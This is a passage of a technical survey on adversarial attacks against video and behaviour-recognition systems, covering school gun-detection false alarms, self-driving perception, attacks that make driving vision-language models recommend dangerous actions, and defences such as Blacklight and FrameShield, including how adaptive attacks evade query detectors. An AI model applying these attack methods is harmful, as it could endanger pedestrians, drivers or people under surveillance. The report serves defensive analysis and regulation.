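| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 pm | Police arrive, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the students' later lawsuit claims that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered Allen and three friends to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no gun.

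People reviewed the alert twice before the police set out. Omnilert's staff looked at the image first, missed the error and forwarded it. The second reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the original had already gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal was supposed to receive alerts only for information.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news site, the principal opened the alert on a phone, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation arrived as a separate text message, and the inspector general found that it was easy to miss while zooming in. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general recommended that all staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone would see alerts in the same format, and that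 the district reconsider how many people receive them. An alert that visibly changed to "cancelled" when someone opened it might have prevented the police response, even with the same detector.

Accounts differ on why the software made the mistake. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. The report found no sign of bias in the software. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part and questions whether the principal would have called the police on white students.

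The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit counts the rest as false positives. This may be a slight overcount, since an alert about a police officer's own gun would be correct but need no call. The students' lawyer said the county has 12 false positives a day, according to WMAR-2 News's *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

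If the lawyer's figure is right, the software has a far lower false positive rate than the imaginary software in the example above. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. At one decision per camera every 10 seconds, 12 false positives a day would be about one in 6.8 million decisions, compared with one in 10,000 in the example. Yet nearly all the alerts would still be false, because guns in schools are so rare.

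The software can also miss guns. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system did not detect a gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The gun was hidden, so the failure may have had more to do with what the cameras could see than with the classifier.

The four students sued the district, the police, Omnilert and others in November 2026. They allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the district had said she didn't know about it. They want the court to stop the schools from using the software until training and procedures improve. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it was sorry for what the students went through and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The court has not ruled on the claims.

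An attacker could use the same weaknesses to cause such a false alarm deliberately. They would need to fool both the software and the first reviewer. A faint perturbation alone would probably not fool the reviewer, who would still see a bag of crisps. But Omnilert's staff did forward an image of a bag of crisps, and armed police then came because a single recipient missed the cancellation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

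Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers adversarial attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't specify a maximum success rate for attacks or a perturbation budget, so developers can't tell from it alone how much resistance is enough.

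Whether a surveillance system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists remote biometric identification, such as finding a known face in a crowd, as well as emotion recognition and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics. It also covers software that monitors workers' behaviour or watches for cheating in exams, and some safety components of critical infrastructure and road traffic. Software that only flags fights or falls, without identifying anyone, is not listed by name. It could still count as high-risk if, for example, it decides where to send police or ambulances first, because the list includes systems that dispatch emergency services.

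These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as some medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

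## What could a wrong label do in a self-driving vehicle?

In a control room, a person usually checks an alarm before anyone acts on it. A self-driving car acts on its own labels within a second or two, which leaves a passenger or remote operator little time to correct a mistake. But the car usually has more information than a surveillance camera provides, and many of its decisions don't depend on recognising an action.

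### Which decisions depend on recognising behaviour?

Much of a car's perception is finding objects in single frames, such as a stop sign, a lorry or a person on the kerb. To tell what those objects are doing, it usually needs several frames. One such task is predicting whether a pedestrian will cross, which *PIP-Net* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) reports doing up to four seconds ahead. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) treats crossing as a hidden intention combined with visible actions such as walking or standing. Its network predicts the pedestrian's next action and uses that prediction to judge their current intention, so an error about the action can also distort the estimate of intention.

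A car may also have to obey a police officer directing traffic. Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2020), in *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded 250 sequences of actors making such gestures. Their models receive the three-dimensional positions of the actors' joints and label the gesture at every time step. A car may also need to judge whether a vehicle in the next lane is about to cut in. Where a human driver must be ready to take over, it may need to detect whether that driver is drowsy or distracted. *Real-time monitoring of driver drowsiness on mobile platforms using 3D neural networks* (2019) uses a three-dimensional convolutional network to detect drowsiness. *Real-Time Driver Monitoring Systems through Modality and View Analysis* (2022) reports that models given single images, which show no motion, detected distracting activities about as well as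 the best video models.

Most attacks on driving systems target objects, not behaviour. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviews 94 physical attacks on 12 tasks, including recognising traffic signs and detecting people and vehicles. The 12 tasks don't include action recognition or pedestrian intention. An earlier survey of more than 150 papers, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), concentrates on classification, detection and re-identification (finding the same person in different pictures). Both surveys are several years old, so there may be later work on attacks against behaviour recognition.

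### From the label to the brakes

In a conventional system, a tracker links detections of the same object across frames. A predictor then estimates where the object will go, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. Suppose the planner slows down when the probability that a pedestrian will cross exceeds 20 per cent. An attack that lowers this probability from 60 to 15 per cent prevents the car from slowing, even though the detector still outlines the person correctly. An error in the other direction makes the car brake when nobody is about to cross, and the car behind may hit it.

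Errors don't always get that far. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) notes that the parts of a detection system left intact can offset the attack's effect, so the paper's method targets several stages at once.

At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres a second. If its camera records 30 frames a second and its classifier takes 16 frames at a time, two consecutive clips last

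32 / 30 ≈ 1.07 seconds, in which the car travels 13.9 × 1.07 ≈ 15 metres.

The car needs another 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Suppose a pedestrian 30 metres ahead starts to cross, and the car brakes as soon as a clip is labelled "crossing". If the first clip is labelled correctly, the car stops about 9 metres short of the pedestrian. If the first two clips are labelled wrongly and the third correctly, the car starts braking after 22 metres and reaches the pedestrian's position at about 33 km/h.

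This example leaves out the delay before the brakes respond, and overlapping clips would provide new labels sooner. It also assumes that nothing else makes the car brake. Once a person is in the lane, the car should stop for them as an obstacle, whatever they are doing. The behaviour label matters most just before the person enters the lane, when it could let the car start braking earlier.

### Two crashes without an attacker

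On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's system had classified her. The table shows the main changes in classification.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
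| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away, which was far enough to stop. But whenever the system changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, even though she was walking steadily across the road. When it finally detected the emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms.

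The crash shows that unstable labels can make a prediction useless even when the sensors detect the person. It doesn't show that a camera attack could cause the same failure, because the labels in the table came from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and described the type of object, not its action. The NTSB said the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

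The second crash involved a mistake about an event. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her too. According to the recall notice Cruise filed the next month, its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi had stopped, but it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view, but that the system neither classified nor tracked her.

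The Cruise crash shows that a wrong label can cause harm by triggering a manoeuvre that would be sensible in another situation. After a minor side impact, it may be right to move out of the lane. But nobody attacked the system, and its crucial error was mislabelling a collision, not a pedestrian's behaviour, so the crash provides little evidence of how easily someone could cause such an error deliberately.

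### Attacks on behaviour classifiers

Researchers have rarely tested black-box attacks on the behaviour tasks in driving. The closest example, *BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024), concerns distracted drivers and uses single images. In its scenario, a driver puts a patch on the dashboard camera so that the system reports safe driving. The researchers estimated gradients from the model's outputs, much as the score-based attacks described earlier do, and applied the patch to pictures of 44 drivers. The table compares this patch with a white-box patch.

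| Classifier | Accuracy with white-box patch | With black-box patch | Without patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 66.0% | 62.8% | 96.8% |
| ResNet50 | 65.7% | 51.2% | 97.6% |
| VGG16 | 60.5% | 75.3% | 98.1% |

The classifier had only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", so 51 per cent accuracy could be close to guessing. These averages don't show how often a distracted driver was labelled safe. If half the pictures showed safe driving, a patch that turned every label into "safe" would give 50 per cent accuracy, and so would one that flipped labels at random. A real sticker on the lens would also be badly out of focus.

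Work on pedestrians has mostly altered data other than video. *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (2021) slightly changes the recorded coordinates of one person's path until the model predicts a collision with someone else. An outsider can't edit the coordinates inside a car, but a pedestrian could in principle walk the altered path. *Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2023) tests a system that uses heart-rate data, so its results aren't evidence about camera-based systems.

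None of the work covered here attacks pedestrian-intention prediction from video or the recognition of traffic officers' gestures. The nearest evidence for gestures is that GEO-TRAP, described earlier, caused a wrong label for 92 to 100 per cent of clips from the Jester dataset. Those were stored clips of people gesturing at a nearby camera, whereas a self-driving car would be moving and the officer at a junction may be 30 metres away.

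Drones and robots that follow gestures would face the same risk, since a wrong label could turn "stop" into "come closer". At low speed, a person may be able to step aside or press a stop button, but a drone in the air or a robot lifting something heavy leaves less room for error. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a related attack on robots that follow written instructions rather than gestures and choose movements from camera images. An attacker places one natural-looking patch in the camera's view to steer the robot towards a chosen action. In the black-box version, the attacker can submit images and instructions but sees only the model's predicted actions.

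### Attacks on driving models that use language

In some research systems, a single vision-language model describes the objects and behaviour on the road and recommends what to do. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) used adversarial patches to attack three of these systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and the patch is an advert on a bus shelter. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and the patch is on a billboard.

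The attacker needs only the model's written answer. They compare its meaning with that of a target sentence, such as an instruction for the driver to accelerate because the road is clear, and use NES to change the patch until the two meanings are similar. The table shows how often the models recommended the dangerous action.

| Model | Crossing | Motorway | Both scenes | Normal rate of unsafe advice |
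|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

The errors lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row. The researchers sampled a frame every half-second, so this is about three to four seconds, or most of the approach to the crossing. The percentages measure bad recommendations, not collisions.

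According to the paper, the attack takes about 6,000 queries per patch and tests each version of the patch under five random changes in position and lighting. If each of those tests needs its own query, the actual total is about 30,000.

An attacker may not know which model a car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), the same group found that patches succeeded on 78.5 to 89.1 per cent of frames against the model they were made for and on 64.7 to 79.4 per cent against the other models. The paper's "transfer rates" of 73 to 91 per cent are ratios, so a patch that succeeds on 80 per cent of frames with its own model and 64 per cent with another has a transfer rate of 80 per cent. OmniDrive's vulnerability score of 0.810 was almost the same as the 0.82 for Dolphins, the most vulnerable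 model, although the paper suggests that OmniDrive's different image encoder partly isolates it from the other models' patches.

Attacks that never query the target can also work. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to invent a plausible chain of reasons for a driving mistake, for example that a red light is green. They then altered the image so that CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, scored it as a closer match to this false account. They also tried to flip CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe.

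In CARLA, the attack cut the driving score of a model called LMDrive by 19 per cent, from 49.29 to 39.99. The score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for violations. Even without an attack, LMDrive completed only 59 per cent of its routes. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, which is about three times the common limit of 8.

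The researchers also put printed patches on a stop sign and an obstacle vehicle, and tested two small robot cars on a hand-built track. The cars completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, but only 2 of 18 with the patches in place. This is a rare physical test of a black-box attack on a driving model, and the drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But the researchers did not test a random pattern of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the attack's design. The paper calls the robots autonomous vehicles, but neither normally drives with a language model. For these tests, the researchers used Dolphins to choose each manoeuvre and a second language model to convert it into wheel speeds and steering.

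*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) is closer to this report's subject, because its attack targets how a video changes over time. The attack first perturbs the objects in selected frames. It then perturbs the areas where objects move, to make the features of neighbouring frames less alike. The table gives the attack's success rates on 800 driving videos from the BDD100K dataset.

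| Target model | Objects only | Objects and movement |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% |

The researchers counted an attack as successful if fewer than half of the words in the two descriptions overlapped. The paper gives "slow down" and "reduce speed" as phrases with the same meaning, but changing one to the other would count as a success because they have no words in common. The measure can also miss a dangerous change of one word, such as "red" to "green". The rates therefore show that the attack changes what the models write, but not how often they describe the road incorrectly.

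The second stage also distorts the video more, lowering its similarity to the original from 0.93 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical, so the gain may not come specifically from disrupting movement. Dolphins, the only one of the three trained specifically for driving, made no additional errors on BDD100K. The researchers suggest that such training gives partial protection, though Dolphins also differs from the others in design.

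Other planners turn camera images directly into a path for the car. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on recorded drives, and on one drive the most resistant planner's score fell by 10.2 per cent. The paper attributes this resistance partly to training on artificially varied images, but the same planner remained highly vulnerable to digital attacks.

### Do such attacks work on commercial cars?

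The best evidence concerns traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one car's system on the road, and described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Because the result comes from a single car, other cars may or may not have the same weakness.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the car, using two surrogate models for each. This gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign type, and they drove past each altered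 sign three times.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer attacks in the original papers. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, and one used an attack that had transferred only 18.9 per cent of the time in its own paper. The published rates therefore did not predict how often the attacks would fail or which ones would work.

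The researchers suggest that the cars' memory helps to explain the failures. Three of the four cars stored a sign after detecting it for one second. They kept it in memory until they passed its position, even if it had been hidden for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack must succeed every time the car checks for it. If the car checks ten times and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of success each time, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 35 per cent. Faking a sign is easier, because one false detection is enough. With a 10 per cent chance at each of the ten checks, a fake sign would work 65 per cent of the time.

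Memory can't explain all the results, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models probably also mattered. For safety, the researchers drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h). At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so it had far more chances to recognise the sign than it would in normal traffic.

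*Dynamic Deception* (2026) presents a fake sign that is active only when several pedestrians walk in a coordinated way. Their T-shirts are printed with a red flower that hides a stop-sign pattern. The researchers made the pattern using a surrogate model and ran their scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The commercial test is a good reason to wait for trials with real cars before assuming that the attack would work on the road.

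A car can't use the same kind of memory for behaviour, because a pedestrian who was waiting a second ago may now be crossing, whereas a stop sign stays where it is. A system that kept the label "waiting" until the car had passed would then mislabel the pedestrian, which is the kind of error the memory was meant to prevent.

### What other sensors can catch, and what they can't

A patch on a bus shelter doesn't change the distance or shape that lidar measures for a pedestrian. A car that brakes for any solid object in its lane could therefore stop even if a camera-based model recommended accelerating. Radar also directly measures how fast an object is approaching, although when a person walks straight across the road, nearly all of that speed comes from the car's own motion. Fernandez and colleagues chose models that use only cameras, so their attack success rates don't show what an attack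 would do to a car with these checks.

LMDrive uses lidar, and the attack by Wang, Zhang and colleagues altered only its camera images. Lidar might have kept the fall in its driving score moderate, but the researchers would have to repeat the test without lidar to find out.

Other sensors are less useful for correcting errors about what an action or signal means. Lidar can confirm that an officer is standing at the junction, but the car may depend on its camera to tell "stop" from "go". Only a camera can see brake lights or where a pedestrian is looking. If the system takes an object's position from lidar and its behaviour from the camera, the combined result will still include the camera's mistake. A second camera may not help if both feed the same network.

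A car can use a detailed map to detect that a stop sign is missing or to lower its confidence in one that appears on a T-shirt. The map can't show an officer who arrived five minutes ago, and it may be wrong near roadworks.

Checks over time work well against brief errors, since a pedestrian can't vanish from one frame to the next. They are weaker against an error that lasts three or four seconds, as in the CARLA tests. They also delay braking. A car at 50 km/h travels another 7.4 metres while it waits for one more 16-frame clip, and Uber's system lost a full second by waiting in this way.

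### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type and reduce them. They must also monitor for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

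The regulation lists threats that every assessment must cover, mostly digital intrusions such as false messages and malicious software updates. The listed threat closest to an adversarial patch is manipulation of the data a sensor collects, and the regulation's example is using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include a patch by the roadside. But the regulation sets no test for such patches and no limit on how often they may succeed.

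UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, and compliance with Regulation 155 counts as proof. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to their own approval rules, so the duty in Article 15 to address adversarial examples doesn't apply to them directly. The United States doesn't apply these UN regulations. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, has published voluntary cybersecurity guidance.

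## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

A defender can limit access to the model, clean each clip before classification, retrain the model, or check its predictions. Each measure has weakened some published attacks, but most also make the system slower or less accurate for ordinary users, even when it isn't under attack.

### Giving the attacker less information

The easiest defence is to return only a label, without the scores that V-BAD, GEO-TRAP and similar attacks depend on. But even without scores, the bullet-screen comment attack described earlier fooled C3D on more than half of the clips, and the patch attack STDE succeeded on every clip. Removing scores also prevents customers of an online service from choosing their own alarm threshold.

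A service can also limit queries. V-BAD needed an average of 3,642 queries for an untargeted attack on I3D, so a limit of 100 a day per account would make the attack take 37 days, though someone with 37 accounts could still finish in one. The limit would hardly affect Gupta and colleagues' attack, which got most of its benefit from ten queries.

### Detecting near-identical queries

An attacker searching for a perturbation has to submit many slight variations on one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) used this difference to detect query attacks on image classifiers. In its ImageNet tests, consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures.

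Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would take too long. On the researchers' server, checking one picture against a million earlier ones took 23 minutes. Blacklight instead reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. The software rounds every brightness value coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and slides a window along the row, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values for small pictures and 50 for large ones.
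3. It combines the contents of each window with a secret random value and hashes the result. Hashing produces a number that looks random and that an attacker can't practically work back from.
4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint.
5. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries. If any of them shares more than a set number of hashes, such as 25, it treats the new query as part of an attack.

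A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows. If an attacker alters one value enough to change its rounded value, at most 20 windows change. On average, only about one hash in the fingerprint would change for every three such alterations, so the original and altered pictures would still match almost perfectly. Two unrelated pictures share few hashes or none.

In tests of five attacks, Blacklight usually detected the attack within two to six queries. Boundary Attack starts from a different picture, so it took more queries to detect, but still fewer than 40 on average. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded. Opening new accounts didn't help the attacker, since Blacklight compares queries from all accounts.

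The same test could work for uploaded videos with some changes. Many people may upload the same popular clip, and Blacklight would flag the copies as an attack. It would suit a fixed camera even less, because a camera facing an empty corridor records almost the same clip all night.

### How attackers adapted

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, showed that these detectors leak information whenever they reject a query. An attacker can use the rejections to learn how different queries must be to avoid detection, then adjust the attack accordingly.

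The researchers adapted six existing attacks in this way and tested them on 100 pictures per dataset. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, the original versions never succeeded, while the best adapted version succeeded every time. The attacks needed more queries than without the detector, but the researchers put the extra cost at only $1 to $18 at online services' prices. Changing Blacklight's settings didn't solve the problem.

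Returning only labels still helped. The targeted score-based attack that succeeded every time took an average of 10,551 queries, while the two targeted label-only attacks took about 28,000 and 38,000 queries and succeeded on 50 per cent of pictures. The comparison is approximate because the two kinds of attack measured perturbation size differently, but it suggests that a service should combine the two defences.

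A detector that bans accounts instead of rejecting queries did worse. An ordinary attack evaded it when spread over fewer than 25 accounts.

*PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021), now mainly of historical interest, was designed to mislead the attacker instead of refusing to answer. A small second network uses the classifier's three highest probabilities to detect queries that try to estimate a gradient. For those queries, the system returns the second most likely label half the time, at random. These swaps reverse half of the directions that HopSkipJump adds up, so their sum tends towards zero.

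On ImageNet, with 50,000 queries, PredCoin raised the median size of HopSkipJump's largest pixel change from 0.6 to 12.2 per cent of the brightness range. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 6.31 percentage points. Since PredCoin changes the labels of only half the pictures it flags, it must have flagged at least 12.6 per cent of the unaltered ones. In a safety system, it would deliberately give some wrong answers about borderline events. Guo and colleagues designed PredCoin to counter label-only attacks on images, and Blacklight was also tested only on images.

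None of these measures stops a transfer attack, because the attacker doesn't need the service's answers or send it a series of similar queries that it could detect. They also can't stop attackers from querying their own copy of a product. Li, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that Blacklight doesn't cover transfer attacks and suggest combining it with adversarial training, described below.

### Shuffling, defence patterns and purification

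Defences that alter the clip before classification can in principle work against both kinds of attack. Temporal shuffling reorders the frames to try to disrupt a perturbation that depends on their order. Another method adds a defence pattern, a perturbation trained to push attacked clips back towards their correct labels.

Tang and colleagues tested both defences against FeatureFool and four other attacks, using C3D and I3D on three datasets. The table shows the range of success rates across the six combinations of model and dataset.

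| Attack | No defence | Temporal shuffling | Defence pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureFool | 70–74% | 62–66% | 64–68% |
| Bullet-screen comments | 70–76% | 46–52% | 46–52% |
| PatchAttack | 52–71% | 43–55% | 46–56% |
| Adv-watermark | 49–61% | 36–48% | 42–49% |
| Sparse-RS | 52–62% | 33–47% | 34–44% |

The defences lowered the comment attack's success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points, but FeatureFool's by only 4 to 9. FeatureFool adds the same pattern to every frame, so shuffling the frames doesn't remove it. Shuffling should be equally weak against any other perturbation that is the same in every frame.

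It is not entirely clear what these rates measure. For PatchAttack against C3D on Kinetics-400, the rate rose from 52 to 56 per cent with a defence pattern. This could be chance, since each test used 100 clips, or the defence could have caused new errors. But the paper also describes the rate as the share of attacks that were "still-successful" after the defence. If that means a share of previously successful attacks, the defences helped considerably more than they appear to in the table.

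The test used only attacked clips, so it doesn't show how often the defences cause unaltered clips to be misclassified. The best indication for shuffling is the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues described earlier, where shuffling hardly changed accuracy on Kinetics-400 under an attack that mostly failed. Shuffling could reduce accuracy much more for actions that depend on the order of events. For example, playing the frames of "sliding hand right" in the wrong order could make the gesture look like a slide to the left.

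*VideoPure* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures or video by removing noise in many small steps. In the usual form of diffusion purification, the defender adds random noise to the clip, then has the diffusion model remove it, hoping to remove the perturbation too. As the linear example near the start of this report showed, random noise barely changes the score, so adding it would leave nearly all of the perturbation's effect. The perturbation disappears only if the diffusion model replaces it with ordinary detail.

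*VideoPure* reports that methods designed for still images are less effective and less efficient on video because video adds a time dimension. Its own method has the classifier label several intermediate versions of the cleaned clip, then decides the final label by vote. The paper reports better overall protection against several attacks than other purification methods provide. The method needs no change to the classifier, but running a diffusion model on every clip adds computation, which matters for a camera that records continuously. Purification may also be a poor defence against patches and captions, since a diffusion model could preserve them as normal parts of the scene.

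### Training the model on attacked clips

Adversarial training attacks the model while it is still learning and trains it to give the right answer anyway. If θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the training loss, which is high when the model is wrong, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner part searches for the perturbation that does the most damage within the budget. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage. The defender has the parameters, so they can use a white-box attack for the inner part. In principle, training this way should also help against query and transfer attacks, because both search for the same kind of perturbation with less information.

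The inner search adds a lot of computation to training. If the search takes ten gradient steps, each update needs about 11 forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. A 32-frame clip also contains 32 times as many values as a single image, so the network processes about 350 times as many values per training example as in ordinary image training.

Adversarial training is harder for video anomaly detection, because many training videos are labelled only as a whole. Training on attacks against those labels protects only the highest-scoring segment, as explained earlier. When Nafez and colleagues trained a detector this way on ShanghaiTech, its AUC was only 37.1 per cent under a stronger, frame-by-frame attack.

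Their method, FrameShield, therefore creates labels for short segments. It first trains an ordinary detector and uses its predictions as provisional labels for the abnormal videos. Many of these labels are wrong, so the researchers also make artificial anomalies by heavily distorting a prominent region of a normal video and moving it along a curved path from frame to frame. They can label these anomalies accurately because they know which frames they altered. They then use both kinds of label in adversarial training. On the abnormal videos in UCF-Crime, the AUC under attack was 15.4 per cent with only provisional labels, 39.4 with only artificial anomalies, and 53.4 with both.

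The table gives FrameShield's AUC in per cent on UCF-Crime and on TAD, a set of traffic videos. "All videos" includes normal ones, while "abnormal only" measures how well the detector finds the event within a video that contains one. Bandit, like NES, is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries.

| Attack | UCF-Crime, all videos | UCF-Crime, abnormal only | TAD, all videos | TAD, abnormal only |
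|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 60.1 | 85.1 | 50.9 |
| White-box | 78.7 | 53.4 | 77.2 | 30.0 |
| NES | 79.8 | 58.1 | 84.2 | 44.5 |
| Bandit | 79.3 | 57.7 | 83.5 | 43.9 |

Without adversarial training, the same detector scored 9.3 per cent on all UCF-Crime videos under the white-box attack, so the improvement is very large. But on TAD, FrameShield was no better than chance at finding the event within an abnormal video, even without an attack. It scored highly there because it could distinguish abnormal videos from normal ones.

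The black-box results are harder to interpret because Nafez and colleagues don't give the number of queries with them and didn't run the same two attacks on an undefended detector. Some of the small drops may therefore reflect weak attacks as much as a strong defence.

FrameShield also makes the detector less accurate on unaltered videos. On UCF-Crime, adversarial training lowered its AUC on these videos from 87.8 to 80.2 per cent, which means the share of pairs in which it ranks a normal frame above an abnormal one rose from 12.2 to 19.8 per cent. Compared with this training, a gentler version scored 2.2 points higher on unaltered videos but 11.6 points lower under attack. The pipeline took about 30 hours on two graphics cards, plus about four hours to train the first detector.

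The most serious limitation is that FrameShield's training and main tests used a perturbation budget of 0.5/255, which is too small for the changes to survive in an ordinary video file. The white-box attacks described earlier used the same budget, but the U3D noise used 8/255, 16 times as much. Training on ShanghaiTech with a budget of 1/255 reduced the AUC on unaltered videos to 68.1 per cent, from 95.4 per cent at 0.5/255. On other versions of the task, raising the budget gradually to 2/255 avoided this drop but brought no clear improvement.

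Adversarial training may help less when developers build on a public backbone and leave it frozen. Nafez and colleagues also adversarially trained two detectors with frozen backbones, RTFM and VAD-CLIP. Under attack on ShanghaiTech, their AUCs were 17.3 and 15.4 per cent, compared with 87.1 for FrameShield, which retrains the backbone. The detectors differ in other ways, but it makes sense that training the last layers can't do much if the attack has already distorted the features they receive. The attack in *From Pretrain to Pain* targets these shared features.

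### Guarantees instead of tests

FrameShield's results cover particular attacks, whereas a certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. PredCoin's designers call it certifiable, but their analysis concerns how well an attacker can estimate a gradient and doesn't guarantee that a given label will stay the same.

Randomised smoothing, a common way to certify image classifiers, shows why useful guarantees are difficult for video. The defender classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p under noise of strength σ, no perturbation shorter than

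R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

If σ is 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, and p is 99.9 per cent, R is about 0.77. If an attacker changes all 4.8 million values in a 32-frame clip by the same amount, the length of the perturbation is about 2,195 times that amount. The guarantee therefore covers such changes only up to 0.77 / 2,195, less than a tenth of one brightness step. To cover the common budget of 8/255 at the same p, σ would have to be about 22 times the whole brightness range, and nothing in the clip would be recognisable.

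A model that combines many similar frames may tolerate more noise than an image classifier, but it is unlikely to tolerate that much. A guarantee against small patches may be more realistic, because a patch leaves most of the clip unaltered and a different kind of proof can use that fact.

### Checking the label with a second model

Instead of making the classifier more resistant, a defender can try to detect when it has been fooled. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, do this with CLIP, the public model that matches pictures with text. Their detector, VLAD, compares 32 frames of the clip with the name of every action and averages the results to get a probability for each. It then measures how far these probabilities, c, differ from the classifier's, a:

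α = ½ [KL(a‖c) + KL(c‖a)].
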